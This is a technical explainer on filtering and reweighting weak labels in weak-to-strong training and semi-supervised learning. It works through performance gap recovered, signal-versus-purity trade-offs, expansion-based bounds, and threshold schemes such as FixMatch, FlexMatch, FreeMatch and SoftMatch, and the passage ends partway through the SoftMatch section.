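# Confidence Thresholding and Loss Reweighting of Weak Labels in Weak-to-Strong Training

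## What is being filtered, and how is success measured?

Weak-to-strong training is fine-tuning a capable AI model on a less capable model's answers. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a particular task after it has learned from a large body of general data. The capable model is the strong student, the less capable one is the weak supervisor, and the supervisor's answers are weak labels. Many weak labels are wrong, and researchers have tried two simple remedies. Filtering, or confidence thresholding, drops the labels that look unreliable. Reweighting keeps every label but makes the doubtful ones count for less. Both depend on telling bad labels from good ones without the right answers, since anyone who had those would train on them instead.

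### The three training runs

The setup comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which was motivated by a concern about how companies train AI assistants. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This only works if the raters can tell good output from bad. The paper's example of a failure is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the request. That situation is hard to study in a clean experiment because nobody has correct answers to score the model against. The paper therefore uses a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the system the human cannot evaluate, on tasks that do have correct answers, called gold labels.

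An experiment takes three training runs:

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on a fresh batch of examples are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

Researchers then score all three models against gold labels on a separate test set. In the first step, the supervisor has to label a fresh batch because it would make unusually few errors on examples it has trained on. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half, training the supervisor on one half and collecting weak labels on the other.

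The training objective rewards the student for copying the weak labels, mistakes included, so it might not be expected to outperform its supervisor. Researchers hope that a large model has already learned most of what the task requires during its general training, so that the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. Results from 2023 partly supported this. When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, it typically recovered about half of the distance to the ceiling on standard language tasks. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with open models (Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B) and found that the student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets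 where there was any room for improvement.

The analogy with human supervisors is imperfect, and Burns and colleagues list two ways in which it probably makes the results look better than they should. Large models learn from human writing, so human errors may be much easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors are for today's students. The pretraining data may also have included the test tasks in some form, performed at human level or better, which would make the right answers easier to elicit than knowledge that no person has written down.

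### Labels, loss and confidence

A weak label is hard if it names one answer and soft if it gives a probability for each answer. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks, which were yes-or-no questions, so a label might be 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. For chess puzzles they used hard labels, each naming the move that the supervisor rated most likely.

Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the label gives probability $q_k$ to answer $k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, the loss on that example is

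$$\ell = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k .$$

With a hard label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to that label. Suppose a student puts 95% on the correct answer and 5% on the wrong one. The loss is about 0.05 if the weak label is correct and about 3.0 if it is wrong, nearly sixty times as large. The labels with the highest loss are therefore often wrong labels on examples the student got right.

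Confidence is a score for how likely a weak label is to be correct. For a supervisor that outputs probabilities, the simplest score is the probability of its top answer. For one that writes out answers, researchers can ask the same question several times and score each answer by how often it appears. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) gives an example in which five tries produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The answer "10%" appears twice, so its score is 0.4.

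A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. To compute it, predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is averaged across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

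A supervisor's confidence can be useful for filtering if its correct labels tend to score higher than its wrong ones, even if it is overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every label is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its good labels from its bad ones. Someone who keeps the top half of the labels needs only the ranking, while someone who keeps everything above 0.9 and expects at least 90% of it to be correct also needs calibration.

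### Filtering and reweighting as one formula

Both remedies multiply each example's loss by a weight before adding up:

$$L = \sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), \tilde y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $\tilde y_i$ its weak label and $f(x_i)$ the student's prediction. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets the weight to 1 if the confidence reaches some threshold and to 0 otherwise. Reweighting allows any non-negative number. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, wrote the loss this way for semi-supervised learning, a neighboring field in which a model labels extra data for its own training. In their account a threshold is one particular weighting function, a step, and it carries an assumption that is rarely true: that all labels above the line are equally trustworthy and all labels below it are worthless. (Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence cut-off, with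 little success.)

We can describe a filter by its retained share, the fraction of weak labels it keeps, and its purity, the fraction of those labels that are correct. Suppose 700 of 1,000 weak labels are correct, and a threshold keeps 400 labels, 360 of them correct. The retained share is 40%, and the filter raises purity from 70% to 90%.

Chen and colleagues extend both quantities to arbitrary weights. The retained share becomes the average weight, and purity becomes the share of the total weight on correct labels. If the 600 labels below the threshold get a weight of 0.25 instead of 0, the average weight rises to 0.55 and the weighted purity falls to about 81%. Reweighting doesn't avoid the trade-off in this example, but it allows intermediate settings.

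Purity also depends on how many labels were correct to begin with. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested a reliability score on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and Omni-MATH, each with its own supervisor. The score ranked correct labels above wrong ones about equally well on both, but the purity of the retained labels was 95% on MATH and 69% on Omni-MATH. The most likely reason is that Omni-MATH is much harder, so fewer of its labels were correct.

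Soft labels change the student's target, as does the auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues propose, while weights change how hard each example pulls the student toward its target. An unsure supervisor produces an unsure soft label, but that label can still pull on the student. On a yes-or-no question, an example's pull on the student's log-odds is proportional to $w(q - p)$, where $w$ is the example's weight, $q$ is the label's probability for yes, and $p$ is the student's. If the student is at 0.9 and the label is at 0.55, the example pulls the student toward indecision. A weight of zero removes that pull.

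### Where the reliability score comes from

The formula doesn't specify how to choose the weights, and methods differ mainly in how they do this. Many compute the score from the supervisor's output, using either its stated probabilities or the agreement among its repeated answers. This requires no gold labels and little extra machinery. Agreement can be measured from answers alone, so Guo and Yang argue that it could work for human supervisors too. The weakness of both measures is that a supervisor can be confidently wrong.

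Another source is the student, since a label on which it has a high loss may be wrong. This has the advantage of using the more capable model's knowledge, but a high loss can also mean that the example is hard and the label is correct. The method is also somewhat circular, because the student's loss depends on the labels it has trained on so far.

Finally, researchers can train a separate model to predict whether a weak label is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations as input. The network needs gold labels to train on, though they can come from a different dataset than the one it filters. They use its score only to filter, but note that it could serve just as well as a loss weight.

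### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}} .$$

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. As EleutherAI points out, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would score 0, even though it would have met its literal training objective. More recent work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), keeps the same three training runs and formula.

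For a worked case, take Guo and Yang's results on Hellaswag, a test that asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. The supervisor, Llama2-7B, scored 80.1%. The student, Llama2-13B, scored 81.2% after training on all the weak labels, and 85.5% after training on gold labels. The student gained 1.1 points out of a possible 5.4, for a PGR of about 20%. The same pair of models gave very different figures on other tasks:

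| Task | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | Gap (points) | PGR | Change in PGR per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellaswag (commonsense) | 80.1% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 5.4 | 20.5% | 19 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 40.4% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 10.5 | 38.7% | 10 points |
| ETHICS (moral judgments) | 79.0% | 67.2% | 84.2% | 5.2 | −225.0% | 19 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.8% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 1.6 | 23.9% | 63 points |

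The last column, 1 divided by the gap, is the main reason to read PGR with care. On GSM8K the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 1.6 points, so one point of accuracy moves PGR by more than 60 percentage points. The reported PGR of 23.9% comes from a gain of 0.4 points, or about five more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. At accuracies this low, the standard error of each score is about 0.65 points, equivalent to some 40 points of PGR. The gap is noisy too. If the ceiling were half a point lower, the same gain would give a PGR of 36%, and if it were half a point higher, 19%. The Hellaswag and MMLU figures aren't necessarily precise either, but dividing by their larger gaps magnifies errors much less.

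Researchers deal with small gaps in several ways. Burns and colleagues report the median across their language tasks, which one task with a tiny gap cannot dominate. EleutherAI left out four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large. They tested several existing methods, including training only on confident weak labels, on a dataset of chat preferences. The best of these recovered 23% of the gap, while AI agents searching for better methods reached 97%. Even when the gap is wide, a method's PGR may not hold on other tasks or models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method's PGR was 94% on mathematics but 47% on coding. A trial of one of the agents' top methods on a production-scale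 model produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

A PGR below 0 means the student did worse than its supervisor. In the ETHICS row, for example, the student finished almost 12 points behind the model that labeled its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found the same on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, where the supervisor had to label images unlike the ones it had trained on. PGR has no lower limit, so a modest loss can produce a huge negative number when the gap is small.

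PGR can also exceed 100%, because the "ceiling" is the result of another training run, not an upper bound. A student may pass it by luck, because some gold labels are wrong, or because a filter selected better training examples. If the supervisor beats the ceiling, PGR is meaningless. In one of Guo and Yang's pairings on Hellaswag, the supervisor scored 89.4%, the ceiling 89.1% and the student 86.6%. The formula would give that student a PGR of over 900%, even though it did worse than both, so Guo and Yang rightly leave the cell blank.

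Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery" of up to 113.9%, which looks like PGR but is measured from the student's performance before any fine-tuning, not from the supervisor's. In one of their experiments, the student trained on unfiltered weak labels has a recovery of 48% by their measure but would have a PGR of 85%. The supervisor scored 43.1%, the student before fine-tuning 65.1%, the student trained on weak labels 69.3%, and the student trained on gold labels 73.8%. Even before fine-tuning, the student would have a PGR of 72%.

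## Why would discarding labels help, and what does it cost?

Filtering by confidence discards correct labels along with wrong ones, so it isn't obvious that it should help. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It is very confident about 5,000 of its labels, and 95% of those are correct. It is fairly confident about another 3,000, of which 75% are correct, and unsure about the last 2,000, of which 55% are correct. Overall, 8,100 of the labels (81%) are correct.

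A strict threshold keeps only the 95% group. The share of correct labels rises from 81% to 95%, but the filter discards 3,350 correct labels to remove 1,650 wrong ones. Whether this improves training depends on how much a wrong label hurts compared with how much a correct one helps.

### What a doubtful label is worth

Code yes as 1 and no as −1, and let $a$ be the probability that a weak label is correct. If errors strike at random, the weak label has the same sign as the gold label with probability $a$ and the opposite sign otherwise. On average it equals the gold label multiplied by

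$$s = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1 .$$

This strength is 0 for a coin flip, 0.1 for the 55% group, 0.5 for the 75% group and 0.9 for the 95% group.

Now suppose the student has to learn how some feature of the input, $x$, goes with the answer. In movie reviews, $x$ might measure how warm the language is. One way to learn this is to multiply $x$ by the label on each example, apply the example's weight $w$, and add up the results. Scale $x$ so that its average square is 1, and let $m$ be the average of $x$ times the gold label. The sum then averages $m\sum ws$, and its variance is about $\sum w^2$ as long as $m$ is small. Squaring the average and dividing by the variance gives $m^2$ times

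$$\text{signal} = \frac{\left(\sum w s\right)^2}{\sum w^2} .$$

The signal of $N$ correct labels with equal weights is $N$, so we can read the signal as the number of correct labels that would teach the student as much. For a filter, the signal is the number of labels kept times $(2 \times \text{purity} - 1)^2$.

| Labels used | Average weight | Purity (weighted) | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 100% | 81% | 3,844 |
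| 95% group only | 50% | 95% | 4,050 |
| 95% and 75% groups | 80% | 87.5% | 4,500 |
| All, in proportion to $s$ | 62% | 88.9% | 4,820 |

The strict threshold is only slightly better than no threshold. The moderate threshold does better even though the labels it keeps are less pure, and weighting does better still. Weights proportional to $s$ are optimal by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and give a signal of $\sum s^2$. With those weights, a label from the 95% group is equivalent to 0.81 of a correct label, one from the 75% group to 0.25, and one from the 55% group to 0.01, so the 2,000 labels in the 55% group are equivalent to 20 correct ones. At full weight, the labels in the 55% group do harm because each adds as much noise as any other label but almost no signal.

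The formula also shows where to put the threshold. Adding a small batch of labels at full weight raises the signal if the batch's strength is more than half the average strength of the labels already kept. The 95% and 75% groups have an average strength of 0.75, so further labels need a strength above 0.375, or an accuracy above about 69%. Labels below that accuracy would lower the signal if added at full weight, even if they are well above chance.

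The improvements are modest in this example. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the signal, so it falls by about 3% with the strict threshold, 8% with the moderate one and 11% with the best weights. Filtering would help more if a larger share of the labels were nearly random.

Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, prove a bound with the same trade-off. For labels that are equally accurate on both answers, their bound on the student's excess error is proportional to $1/(s\sqrt{N})$, or one over the square root of the signal. They also tested selection on seven text datasets, with labels from simple rules such as keyword matches. They kept the labels that agreed with those of similar examples, and this beat using every label in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, student and method for merging the rules. The average gain was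 3.65 points. However, they used gold labels to choose how much to keep, and keeping everything was one of the options, so selection was unlikely to do worse than using every label.

The absolute number of labels matters too. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly but was only about as accurate as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000 labels, it was more accurate than the supervisor. Discarding half of the labels might therefore leave too few for the student to outperform its supervisor if there were 150 to start with, but this is unlikely if there were 10,000.

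### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that errors are independent of the input. The feature $x$ must predict the right answer equally well in all three groups, and the supervisor's mistakes must not be concentrated on any particular kind of question. Lang and colleagues need a similar assumption for their bound. It is fairly plausible in their motivating case, where the labels come from radiologists' notes and the student sees only the X-ray images. It is much less plausible when the weak model reads the same text as its student.

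The weights also require calibrated confidence, since they use the actual value of $s$.

Finally, $m$ has to be small, meaning that no single feature nearly determines the answer. If a feature's correlation with the right answer exceeds about 0.6, wrong labels become the main source of noise, and the strict threshold beats the moderate one. A strong student may well have such a feature from its general training, but then it needs few labels to find the feature, and the choice of threshold matters less.

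### Soft labels already carry weights

On the scale from −1 to 1, a soft label of 95% yes becomes 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and one of 55% no becomes −0.1. A calibrated soft label is therefore the hard label $\tilde y$ multiplied by its strength $s$. If the student predicts $f$ and trains on squared loss, the loss on one example is

$$(f - s\tilde y)^2 = f^2 - 2s\tilde y f + s^2 .$$

Only the middle term involves both the label and the prediction. With a hard label it would be $-2\tilde y f$, so the soft label has the effect of a hard label with weight $s$, the best weight in the calculation above. The match isn't exact, because multiplying the whole loss by $s$ would also shrink the $f^2$ term. The soft-label loss keeps that term at full size, which moves the student's predictions closer to zero but, under the same assumptions, doesn't change which answer they favor. With cross-entropy, when the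 student's prediction is 50%, the gradient with respect to its log-odds is exactly $s$ times as large for a soft label as for a hard one.

Calibrated soft labels thus reach the full signal of 4,820 without a filter. Dropping the 55% group lowers the signal to 4,800, and keeping only the 95% group lowers it to 4,050. This may help explain why Burns and colleagues, who used soft labels for their language tasks, had little success with a confidence cut-off.

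The idea that soft labels contain weights comes from distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output probabilities. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that the teacher's probability for the correct class acts as a weight on the gold label in the student's gradient. They asked whether distillation was just a form of example weighting. With many classes it can be more than that, because a soft label also shows which wrong answers are nearly right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so its soft label doesn't contain this extra information.

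Statisticians have a related argument for soft labels. If a soft label gives the true probability of each answer for an input, it replaces a randomly drawn label with its average, which reduces the variance of the training loss. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the best teacher is then the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

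Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, compares the two approaches on a different task. A classifier estimates whether each person belongs to some group, and a regression then estimates how membership relates to an outcome. Keeping only confident cases and rounding them to yes or no generally biases the estimate, and its variance grows as the threshold removes more cases. Using the calibrated probabilities avoids both problems. But the result is about a regression coefficient, and Kurbucz notes that it doesn't show which approach gives the more accurate classifier. The result also requires probabilities that stay calibrated within every subgroup the regression controls for, which is stricter than ordinary calibration.

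Filtering becomes useful again when the supervisor is overconfident. Suppose it assigns confidences of 99%, 95% and 90% to the three groups, but their real accuracies are still 95%, 75% and 55%. The ranking is right, but the soft labels now give the 55% group far too much weight, and the signal falls to about 4,120. Dropping that group raises it to about 4,590. The main reason to add a threshold to soft labels is therefore that it can help when the supervisor's probabilities are wrong but their order is right.

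### Filtering changes which inputs the student sees

So far we have considered only how many questions the filter removes and how accurate their labels are, not which questions it removes. In practice, a supervisor tends to be unsure about certain kinds of question, so a confidence threshold removes those kinds from the training set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that even their learned reliability score favored easier examples.

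In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) reject the random-error model for weak supervisors, because a trained model is a fixed function of its input that gets some inputs right and others wrong. If a student beats such a supervisor, the explanation must lie in how the inputs relate to each other.

They divide the student's success into two parts. *Pseudolabel correction* means the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples that have them. *Coverage expansion* means the student does well on the kinds of example that have no label, because the supervisor abstained or a filter removed the label. A threshold moves examples from the labeled set to the unlabeled one.

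Both parts rely on neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same review. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a review but labels many of its paraphrases correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the wrong label without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so fitting the mistake leads to a higher training loss than ignoring it.

For the labeled examples that share a correct answer, the bound on the student's true error is

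$$\text{error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of weak labels that are wrong, $d$ is the fraction of them the student disagrees with, and $r$ is the fraction of examples on which the student does not give all the neighbors the same answer. The expansion $c$ measures how well correctly labeled examples connect to wrongly labeled ones. If $c$ is 0.8, any large enough set containing half of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among more than 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. The theorem needs this only for sets that the student could produce. Without expansion, the guarantee would be no better than $d + \alpha$.

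In the final version of the paper, Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails if the student's model class can reproduce the weak labels exactly. A student therefore can't make the bound small by fitting every weak label so that $d = 0$.

They tested the theory on movie reviews, using as the supervisor a crude rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and abstained on ties. Among negative reviews with a label, expansion was high (0.85), the rule was wrong 11% of the time, and the student was wrong at most 4% of the time over five training runs. Among positive reviews with a label, expansion was only 0.50, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, and the student was wrong 35% of the time in its worst run. The bound correctly separated the two cases. On reviews where the rule had abstained, the student was wrong at most 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29%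 for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is one small experiment with a linear classifier, and they could only estimate expansion heuristically.

For the unlabeled examples, Lang and colleagues prove a second bound. If the student treats all neighbors alike, and leaving aside a cut-off for very small sets, it simplifies to

$$\text{error} \le \frac{d - c\alpha}{c(1 - 2\alpha)} ,$$

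where $c$ now measures how well unlabeled examples connect to labeled ones. A stricter threshold should lower $\alpha$, which helps with correction and, other things equal, with expansion. But it also leaves fewer labeled neighbors for each unlabeled example, which can lower $c$, and more of the test questions resemble examples that the student never saw.

In the running example, going from the moderate threshold to the strict one cuts $\alpha$ from 12.5% to 5% and raises the unlabeled share of the data from 20% to 50%. Suppose the share of labels the student disagrees with is one percentage point higher than the share that are wrong, and $c$ starts at 0.8. If $c$ stays there, the bound on unlabeled examples falls from about 6% to 3%. If $c$ drops below about 0.59, the bound is worse than it was at the moderate threshold, even though the labels are more accurate. At 0.3, the bound is 17%.

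In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of hard questions in filtered mathematics data. They read the theory as implying that filtering helps correction but hurts expansion. That reading is reasonable but stronger than what the theorems establish. Lang and colleagues explicitly do not specify how error depends on the amount of coverage, because they saw no consistent relationship in practice.

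A later theoretical paper, *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), deals more directly with which examples to keep. It studies a linear classifier trained on labels from an imperfect linear rule. A selector ranks examples by their distance from its own decision boundary, so distant examples count as easy and close ones as hard. With plentiful data, a nearly perfect selector and a fixed share of examples to keep, it is best to keep the easiest examples if the labels are poor and the hardest if the labels are nearly perfect. This is probably because a poor labeling rule makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary, where the hard examples are.

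In the ImageNet experiment, the same model labeled and selected the images. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. A confidence threshold keeps easy examples, so this result supports using one with a weak supervisor. But the theorem compares ways of keeping the same number of examples, so it doesn't show that filtering beats using every example. In the simulations that varied this number, keeping every example worked best whenever labels were poor or data was scarce, but those simulations tested only hard and random subsets, not easy ones.

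Discarding labels can also change the mix of inputs the student trains on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider data with a minority group, such as images in which an object appears against an unusual background. They prove that the student's gain over its supervisor shrinks with the squared difference between the minority's share of the weakly labeled data and its share of the supervisor's training data. A threshold on weak labels could create such a difference if it removes a larger share of the minority than of the majority, though they didn't analyze such thresholds. Their remedy is to train the student on all the weak labels first, then retrain it on the examples about which the student itself is confident.

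We therefore can't tell from purity alone whether a filter has helped. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for linear students that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits, and that no amount of unlabeled data can determine this in general.

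## How do semi-supervised methods set a confidence threshold?

Much of the work on choosing a threshold comes from semi-supervised learning, where researchers have gold labels for a few examples and none for the rest. A standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with gold labels for as few as 40 of them. The model learns from the labeled photographs, predicts labels for the rest, and trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels. Many pseudo-labels are wrong at first, so deciding which ones to train on is much like filtering weak labels, except that the supervisor and the student are the same model, which keeps changing as it trains.

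### Training on the model's own labels

The simplest method has no threshold. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, took the model's top class for each unlabeled example as a hard label and refreshed these labels at every training step. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{gold}} + \alpha(t)\,L_{\text{pseudo}} ,$$

where $\alpha(t)$ is 0 for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), rises steadily to 3 by epoch 600, and stays there. At any given time every pseudo-label has the same weight, but their collective weight grows as the model improves. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 gold labels and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000.

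According to Lee, a model can learn from its own guesses because training on them makes its predictions on unlabeled examples more confident, which pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. The boundary should lie in those regions if the classes form separate clusters.

The model also becomes more confident in its mistakes, because it trains on a wrong label and then assigns it again. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) that naive pseudo-labeling overfits to wrong labels in this way. One of their remedies was to include a minimum number of gold-labeled examples in every training batch, though a confidence threshold is the more common remedy.

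The best-known version is that of Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. For each unlabeled image, the model sees a lightly altered copy, perhaps shifted or flipped, and a heavily distorted one. Let $q_i$ be its predicted probabilities on the light copy, $\hat y_i$ its top class there, and $p_i$ its predictions on the distorted copy. For $n$ unlabeled images, the pseudo-label loss is

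$$L_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\max q_i \ge 0.95]\,\bigl(-\log p_i(\hat y_i)\bigr) .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model's confidence is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. An image that falls below this threshold contributes nothing at that step, but it can be used at a later step with a new label.

FixMatch probably owes its accuracy more to the distorted copies than to the threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, reran plain pseudo-labeling with the same 0.95 threshold. With 250 gold labels on CIFAR-10, plain pseudo-labeling had an error rate of 46.5%, compared with 4.9% for FixMatch. FixMatch used more unlabeled images per batch, but the distorted copies probably account for most of the gap. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with light ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

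They also varied the threshold on one set of 250 gold labels. The retained share and purity here are from the end of training:

| Threshold | Retained share | Purity | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 93.6% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 96.5% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 97.9% | 5.05% |

The differences among the stricter thresholds are small enough to be noise, but very low thresholds were clearly worse. Raising the threshold also reduced the model's own mistakes. Between 0.25 and 0.95, the wrong labels in use fell from 6.4% of all the unlabeled images to 3.4%, a drop of 3.0 points. The stricter threshold excluded only 1.9% of the images, so even if all of their labels were wrong, at least 1.1 points must have come from the model making fewer mistakes. Earlier in training, the filter had kept out wrong labels that would otherwise have reinforced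 the model's errors.

Even FixMatch doesn't always use a threshold of 0.95. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Sohn and colleagues lowered it to 0.7 when 10% of the images had gold labels and to 0.9 when only 1% did.

### Why the threshold might need to move

Early in training, a model rarely assigns 95% probability to any class, so a fixed threshold at that level excludes most of the data. Sohn and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the model trains first on its most confident labels and gradually adds more. Later papers mostly treat the exclusion as a waste of data.

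Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, use a simple example to argue that the threshold should rise during training. There are two classes, the input is a single number $x$, and the boundary between the classes is at 0. The model's probability for the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-kx})$, where $k$ grows as the model becomes more confident. An example then passes a threshold $\tau$ if

$$|x| > \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} .$$

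With $\tau = 0.95$ and $k = 1$, only examples more than 2.9 from the boundary pass. When $k$ reaches 3, examples just 1.0 away also pass, so the same threshold is much looser. To keep the cutoff at a distance of 1 as $k$ rises from 1 to 3, the threshold would have to rise from 0.73 to 0.95. The boundary doesn't move, so the model's answers stay the same, and the threshold has to change only because the confidence scale does.

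One way to move it is on a schedule. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, apply the threshold to the loss rather than to the confidence, and keep a pseudo-label if its loss is at most

$$\rho_t = \max\left(\hat\rho \times 1.27^{-(t-1)},\; 0.05\right),$$

leaving out a constant very close to 1. Here $\hat\rho$ is the model's average loss on the gold-labeled examples after a warm-up, and $t$ goes up by one every nine epochs. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, so the schedule ends near FixMatch's threshold. If $\hat\rho$ is 1, the schedule starts at a probability of 37% and reaches its end after 13 reductions, or 117 epochs. Training lasts 1,024 epochs, so in that case Dash would have a fixed threshold for most of it.

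*Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2021) instead adds pseudo-labeled examples gradually, in rounds. It restarts the model from fresh parameters before each round, so mistakes can carry over only through the labels. With 4,000 gold labels on CIFAR-10, the method reached an error rate of 5.1%. Sohn and colleagues measured 16% for plain pseudo-labeling, although the two papers used different code.

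Wang and colleagues do away with the schedule and set the threshold to a running average of the model's confidence:

$$\tau_t = \lambda\,\tau_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar q_t .$$

Here $\bar q_t$ is the average confidence on the current batch of unlabeled examples, and $\lambda$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the threshold change slowly. With $C$ classes, the threshold starts at $1/C$, the confidence of a model that is guessing, and rises as the model becomes more confident. No one has to choose the threshold by hand, but the rule relies on average confidence being a good measure of how much the model has learned.

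### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can exclude nearly all the examples of a class that the model finds difficult. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for classes in which the model makes few confident predictions. Let $\sigma(c)$ be the number of unlabeled examples that the model assigns to class $c$ with confidence above a base threshold $\tau$. The simplest form of their rule is

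$$\tau(c) = \frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma(c')}\,\tau .$$

Suppose three classes have 900, 450 and 90 confident predictions, and the base threshold is 0.95. The ratios to the largest count are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the thresholds are 0.95, 0.475 and 0.095. With three classes, the top probability is always at least one third, so the rule doesn't filter out any predictions of the third class.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced each ratio $r$ with $r/(2-r)$, which lowers the middle thresholds further. In the example, the thresholds become 0.95, 0.317 and 0.05, so the second class is also unfiltered. They found that a minimum threshold of 0.5 slightly improved results, but left it out to avoid adding another setting.

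Early in training, the counts are too small to be reliable. If unused examples outnumber the confident predictions for the largest class, the number of unused examples replaces the largest count in the denominator. With 3,000 unlabeled examples, 1,560 would be unused, and the simple rule would give thresholds of about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.05, so all three classes start with low thresholds.

The rule treats a low count as a sign that a class is hard to learn, which makes sense only if the classes are about equally common, as *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) points out. A rare class also has few confident predictions, however well the model knows it, so its threshold stays low and wrong labels get in. Zhang and colleagues think this is why their method did badly on SVHN, a set of house-number digits in which some digits are more common than others. With 1,000 gold labels,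 the error rate was 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for the fixed threshold. (Later methods try to repair this for skewed classes.)

Wang and colleagues also scale their threshold by class, but use the model's average predicted probability for each class instead of a count. If the averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the overall threshold is 0.9, the class thresholds are 0.9, 0.54 and 0.36. These thresholds are usually less extreme than those based on counts, because an uncertain prediction still adds to a class's average.

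### A weight instead of a threshold

SoftMatch, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces the cut-off with a smooth curve. Let $\mu$ and $v$ be running estimates of the mean and variance of the model's confidence. A label with confidence $q$ has weight

$$w(q) = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(q-\mu)^2}{2v/4}\right) & \text{if } q < \mu, \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

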